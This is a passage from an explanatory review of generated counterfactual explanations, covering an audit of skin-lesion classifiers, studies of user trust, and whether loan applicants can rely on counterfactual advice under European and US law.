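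3. Two dermatologists independently looked at each pair, chose the picture that looked more like melanoma and noted every difference they could see. They did not know which classifier the pair came from or which picture it had called malignant.
4. The researchers counted how often each difference appeared, and whether it was stronger in the benign or the malignant version.

Two features of this design limit the generator's influence. First, the generator produces both pictures in a pair, so if it slightly blurs everything, the blur will not show up as a difference. Second, to teach the generator to be realistic, the new version compares its output with real images in general. The original method compared it with real images that had received the requested score, which rewarded the generator for copying anything common in those images, whether or not the classifier used it.

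DeGrave and colleagues go too far in concluding that every attribute that differs within a pair matters to the classifier. The generator may still change two attributes together if they usually occur together in its training data, as the decoder did with the matching temperature sensors.

The most common difference was the darkness of the lesion, which the dermatologists noted in most pairs. Like dermatologists, most of the classifiers treated a darker lesion as more likely to be malignant. ModelDerm did the reverse on dermoscopic images, which were not in its training data.

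Other differences were more worrying. Hair on the surrounding skin usually shifted the classifiers' predictions for dermoscopic images towards benign, and more textured skin had the same effect on Scanoma and ModelDerm. A pinker background shifted DeepDerm's predictions towards benign and Scanoma's towards malignant, although the tint of a photograph can depend on the lighting or the camera. The dermatologists noted a difference in pinkness in 42 per cent of SIIM-ISIC's dermoscopic pairs, the highest share for any of the five classifiers.

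Of the classifiers, Scanoma best matched the dermatologists' judgments of which picture in a pair looked more like melanoma, but others were more accurate. If the dermatologists had judged the classifiers only by how sensible the pictures looked, they might have preferred a less accurate one.

### Checking the findings on real images

The finding about pink tint has the strongest support, because DeGrave and colleagues could test it without a generator. They shifted the colour of all 20,260 real dermoscopic images by a fixed amount in different directions and ran the classifiers again. The shift is arithmetic on colour values, so it does not change the lesion's shape or the skin's texture. As with the counterfactuals, pinker images moved DeepDerm's output towards benign and Scanoma's towards malignant. The largest change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output, on a scale from 0 to 1.

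The "pinker skin" that the dermatologists saw could have meant inflammation around the lesion, but in this test a uniform shift in colour was enough to reproduce the effect. A clinic could therefore get different answers for the same patient after changing its lights or camera.

Most of the other findings have no such check. No reliable tool can add or remove an abnormal pattern of pigment, for example, while leaving everything else in the image unchanged. The only evidence for these findings is the counterfactuals themselves and the fact that the classifier's answer changed as intended.

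DeGrave and colleagues also retrained some generators independently and found that the same attributes still differed between the benign and malignant versions. This provides some direct evidence on retraining, which most methods lack, and makes it less likely that the findings were accidents of a single training run. But the retrained generators used the same design and data, so they could also share the same mistakes.

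In counterfactuals generated from clinical photographs, the malignant version often had darker surrounding skin, especially for the SIIM-ISIC classifier, which was trained only on images of light skin. The classifier might be biased against people with darker skin, or it might be reacting to poor lighting. The researchers consider both possibilities concerning, but the generators could not separate skin tone from lighting, so the pictures cannot show which is right. Testing the classifier on photographs of people with different skin tones, taken in the same light, would help distinguish them.

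The audit can also miss faults. The dermatologists could report only what they could see and describe, so a faint pattern that affects a classifier would probably go unnoticed. The screening may have removed evidence of other faults, since it kept an image only if all five generators handled it well. How often the dermatologists reported a difference also doesn't measure how strongly it affects the classifier, because some differences are easier to see than others.

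An audit like this takes a lot of work. Training each generator took between a week and a month on one graphics processor. The dermatologists needed about half an hour for 20 pairs, so the 960 pairs from the five classifiers would take one person about 24 hours. The researchers also needed the classifiers' weights, which some developers refused to share. For the phone apps, they extracted the weights from the files that users download.

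The study did not test whether the dermatologists could have found the same faults with less effort. DeGrave and colleagues argue that heatmaps would have missed most of them, because a heatmap shows which parts of a picture affect the classifier's output, and a tint covers the whole picture. They also argue that comparing real images classified as benign with ones classified as malignant would turn up many differences the classifier doesn't use. The results of Sixt and colleagues partly support this, since people found the colour bias more often with counterfactuals than with ordinary pictures, but counterfactuals had no significant advantage overall.

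*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) treats generated images as a source of hypotheses from the start. It trains a generator to work with a finished classifier, and a team of experts then considers what the changes in the images might mean. According to Google Research, one of the classifiers it examined predicts a person's race from a chest X-ray, an ability that surprised researchers. Experts have no established explanation for this, so they cannot judge an image by whether it agrees with what they already know. They need a separate test, like the colour shift, to find out whether the suggested feature is the one that matters.

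### Did trust follow understanding?

Mertes and colleagues measured both trust and understanding in the same people. The counterfactual group understood the classifier better than the LRP group and also trusted it more. The researchers report that the LIME group trusted the classifier about as much as the counterfactual group did, despite understanding it less, and suggest that this trust may have been unjustified. But the t value (−0.29) and p value (0.07) they give for the trust comparison cannot both be correct. If the p value is right, the LIME group may have trusted the classifier somewhat less than the counterfactual group did.

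The greater trust may also have been unwarranted. The researchers chose the 12 X-rays so that the classifier was wrong about exactly half of them, although it was right about 92 per cent of X-rays overall. Participants learned the classifier's answers but not the correct diagnoses, so their trust could reflect how well they understood the classifier or how much they liked the pictures, but not how accurate it was on these X-rays. Mertes and colleagues did not report whether the participants who predicted best also trusted the classifier most.

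People might trust an explanation less if they knew a second model had helped make it. In the survey by Metta and colleagues, users could read in ABELE's interface that the example images were synthetic, but not that a separately trained autoencoder had produced them or that its errors varied. The autoencoder's typical error ranged from 0.08 for the most common type of lesion to 0.24 for the rarest, so users had most reason to be cautious when the lesion was rare.

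The other studies give less information on this. Mertes and colleagues describe a tutorial that taught participants to read the X-rays and the explanations, but do not say whether it mentioned the generator. The dermatologists in DeGrave and colleagues' audit must have known that the images were artificial, because they had screened them for flaws. In Sixt and colleagues' study, the classifier made its own counterfactuals, so there was no separate generator to tell participants about.

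None of these experiments compared people who knew about the second model with people who did not. A researcher could show two groups the same counterfactuals and tell only one group how a generator had made them. The examples would include cases in which the classifier is wrong or the generator has added an irrelevant change. Telling people about the generator would be useful if it lowered their trust only in those cases. If it lowered trust equally in every case, people would need more specific information about where the generator fails.

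## Can a person refused a loan rely on a generated counterfactual?

Researchers study recourse because a person refused a loan usually wants to know what to do next. She may work for months to follow a counterfactual, so misleading advice harms her more than a wrong belief about the model would. This is the strongest practical reason to want realistic counterfactuals. For example, advice to change one feature is useless if that feature cannot change without others changing too.

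Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, illustrate this with a lender that considers income and length of employment. Suppose its formula, with income in thousands of pounds, is

score = 0.1 × income + 0.5 × years in current job − 6

An applicant who earns 40 and has been in her job for three years scores −0.5, and the lender refuses her. The formula would approve her if she earned 5 more, so she finds a new job that pays 45. But her years in the job fall to zero, and her score drops to −1.5. In a new job, she would need an income of 60 to be approved. If she had stayed for six more months and received a raise of 2.5, half the increase in the explanation, she would have scored zero, which is enough for approval.

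Wachter and colleagues anticipated part of this problem and suggested calculating changes in income together with changes in career, so that the counterfactual describes a realistic situation. They also pointed out that producing a counterfactual requires no knowledge of cause and effect in the world, because it describes only the model. That is true of an explanation, but advice about changing jobs depends on the effects of a new job.

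### Realistic is not the same as achievable

A generator trained on the lender's records learns which incomes and job lengths occur together. If each applicant appears in the records only once, the generator can learn how high earners differ from low earners, but not what happens when one person's pay rises. People who earn 60 may typically have spent ten years in their jobs, but a raise does not add years to anyone's employment. Even a generator that matched the records perfectly would have this limitation.

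Barocas and colleagues argue that advice can reliably account for such links only if the model's features are among the real causes of the outcome. Hand-written rules help less. For example, FCx's rule that age cannot fall excludes counterfactuals in which the applicant gets younger, but it doesn't show the applicant how to reach one that is possible.

A change that an applicant could make may still be the wrong one to recommend. Suppose she could qualify with either £5,000 more income or six more months in her job. If earning the raise would take six months of exhausting work, she would do better to wait. If she needs the money now and can move to a much better-paid job, higher income may be the more useful recommendation. The usual distance measures cannot distinguish these cases, because they scale each feature by how much it varies in the data. A year of employment might be equivalent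 to £5,000 of income in one lender's data and £10,000 in another's, but neither figure reflects how hard the change would be for her.

The lender also knows little about the rest of the applicant's life. She may need a new job for its health insurance, even if keeping her current one would help her get credit. If the explanation doesn't mention length of employment, she may change jobs to raise her income without realising that the move counts against her.

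Barocas and colleagues identify three further assumptions, all about the model. The first is that it stays the same, although lenders routinely retrain credit models and may do so while the applicant is still making the changes. The second is that moving in the recommended direction always helps. A model might favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, so an applicant who overshot the target could be refused again. The third is that the only outcomes are approval and refusal. Following a counterfactual may lead to an expensive loan, and the changes needed for a cheap one may be quite different.

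### What one applicant pays for realism

The toy lending model used earlier, 0.05 × income − 0.1 × debt − 1, shows how a generator can increase the changes a refused applicant has to make. The simple decoder raises both her income and her debt, because the two rise together in the bank's records.

| Situation | Income | Debt | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 40 | 15 | −0.5 | Refused |
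| Nearest counterfactual | 42 | 11 | 0 | Approved |
| Higher income only | 50 | 15 | 0 | Approved |
| Generated counterfactual | 60 | 20 | 0 | Approved |
| Halfway to the generated counterfactual | 50 | 17.5 | −0.25 | Refused |

In the generated counterfactual, the applicant borrows more and gets twice the raise she would need if her debt stayed the same. The extra borrowing is unnecessary for approval and cancels half the benefit of the raise. If she makes only half of each change, the bank refuses her again, although the same income with her old debt would have been enough.

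The nearest counterfactual may not be easier to achieve than the generated one. The applicant might find it hard to pay off 4 units of debt with 2 more units of income. The generated counterfactual could even be a good forecast if the only better-paid jobs were in a city where she would need a larger mortgage. The decoder cannot be used to check whether this is so.

How much unnecessary extra income the counterfactual includes also depends on how closely a person fits the pattern. This decoder can cross the approval boundary at only one point, so every refused applicant gets the same target, an income of 60 and a debt of 20. A more cautious borrower with an income of 30 and a debt of 8 scores −0.3. She needs only 6 more income, but the generated counterfactual adds 30, along with 12 more debt. That is five times the necessary raise, compared with twice for the first applicant. Real generators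 are more flexible, but the example suggests that the people worst served may be those whose finances are unusual in the lender's records.

Measuring this burden would require data on people's circumstances. Barocas and colleagues argue that the same change can be easy for one person and hard for another, but their argument is conceptual. The number of changed features does not measure the burden either. REVISE changed more features than a direct search did, but several small changes may be easier than one large payment. Barocas and colleagues recommend following refused applicants over time to see what they do and which of them later succeed.

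### What European law requires

In the leading European case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her credit as too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the information it sent her implied that her credit was very good.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such fully automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that this is a genuine right to an explanation. However complex its system is, the company must explain concisely and intelligibly the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed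 description of every step is enough.

The court also held that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual. Counterfactuals are therefore an acceptable explanation in a case like hers, but not compulsory. The judgment sets no rule for choosing among them and does not require them to be minimal, realistic or achievable.

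Both the nearest and the generated counterfactual in the table would have led to a different result, but the generated one overstates how much had to change, and a reader could take it to mean that the model rewards debt. An applicant could argue that this misdescribes the principles "actually applied", but the judgment does not address that argument.

It also does not mention generators. The duty covers the procedure that produced the credit rating, and a generator that runs only after the refusal is not part of that procedure. The most natural reading is therefore that a lender does not have to disclose it. If a court did consider the generator relevant, the lender could not withhold it simply by calling it a trade secret. The Court of Justice requires companies to give allegedly secret information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

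Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects someone, and that person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision need not be fully automated, but the right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. Systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as the leasing federation Leaseurope notes. Article 86 does not mention counterfactuals or the tools that produce explanations.

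The start date is not entirely clear. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. Amendments postponed the first three sections of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to apply already. But the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, and a lender might argue that the right has little effect until those rules apply.

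### What American lenders must tell applicants

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its principal reasons or tell them that they can ask for them. This requirement long predates counterfactual explanations. *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation by the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), requires the reasons to accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, without leaving out a principal one. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without further detail.

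The interpretation suggests choosing the reasons by comparing the applicant's score on each factor with the average among people who only just qualified, or with the average among all applicants, but it does not require a particular method. The two comparisons can give different main reasons. In the toy model, the refused applicant's income contributes 2 to her score and her debt contributes −1.5. Suppose people who only just qualified have an average income of 44 and an average debt of 12, which contribute 2.2 and −1.2. She falls 0.2 short on income and 0.3 short on debt, so debt is the main reason. If all applicants average an income of 50 and a debt of 16, the contributions are 2.5 and −1.6. Compared with them, she falls short only on income, so income is the main reason.

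A lender may use another method if its results are substantially similar to those of either suggested method. A generated counterfactual might fail this test. If the generator changed a feature that the model ignores, the lender could not list that feature as a reason. A counterfactual that mentions only the easiest changes could also leave out a principal reason, such as something the applicant cannot change. A notice based on the generated counterfactual in the table could correctly list "debt" without revealing that the counterfactual had increased the applicant's debt.

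These rules were still in place in late 2026. The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) withdrew 67 guidance documents, including one on refusals based on complex algorithms, but that guidance was not binding and the regulation did not depend on it. The CFPB then amended Regulation B itself, with effect from July 2026. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three main changes, including the end of liability for neutral-looking practices that disadvantage a protected group, but none of them concerns the notices.

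Regulation B and its interpretation do not require a lender to disclose a generator, but if a report from a credit bureau or similar company contributed to a refusal, the lender must name that company, as the news site PYMNTS explains in *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). An applicant can therefore learn who supplied the data about her without being able to learn the source of the model that shaped her explanation.

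From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado must disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show people all the data the AI used to refuse them a loan, and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, 2026, *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*). The duties Crosman describes concern the decision and its data, so they would help an applicant whose debt was recorded incorrectly, but not one whose counterfactual contained an unnecessary debt.

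### Who chooses the generator?

The lender or its software supplier will normally choose the generator, since they have the model and the records needed to train it. Whoever supplies an explanation can shape it, so Barocas and colleagues argue that lenders should, at the very least, disclose how they generate explanations, and that the law should require this. Their proposal predates most of the generators described here but applies to them too.

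Barocas and colleagues also consider giving applicants several counterfactuals, or a tool for trying out changes. A borrower who cannot pay off debt could look for a way to qualify through income alone. But with enough results, someone might be able to reconstruct the model, so lenders have a reason to limit them. Tailoring the advice to each applicant has a different drawback, because the lender would need to know about her health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues suggest exploring a legal duty to act in the applicant's interest, like the one lawyers owe their clients.

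An applicant needs to know which of the proposed changes the model required. Telling her that the bank used an autoencoder would not help her much. The bank can identify the required changes by undoing each change on its own, as with the temperature alarms. With an income of 60 and her original debt of 15, she would score 0.5, so the bank could tell her not to borrow more. An auditor could use more detail, such as the generator's training data and how accurately it reproduces unusual applicants.

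Even then, she could not be sure that the bank would approve her later. Barocas and colleagues report that Wachter and colleagues have proposed treating a counterfactual as a promise that the lender must keep even if its model changes. None of the European or federal American provisions described above requires this. A promise would also make the choice of counterfactual more important. The bank might promise approval only at an income of 60 and a debt of 20. An applicant who raised her income to 50 and kept her debt at 15 would satisfy today's model, but she would have no claim if the bank had replaced that model by the time she reapplied.
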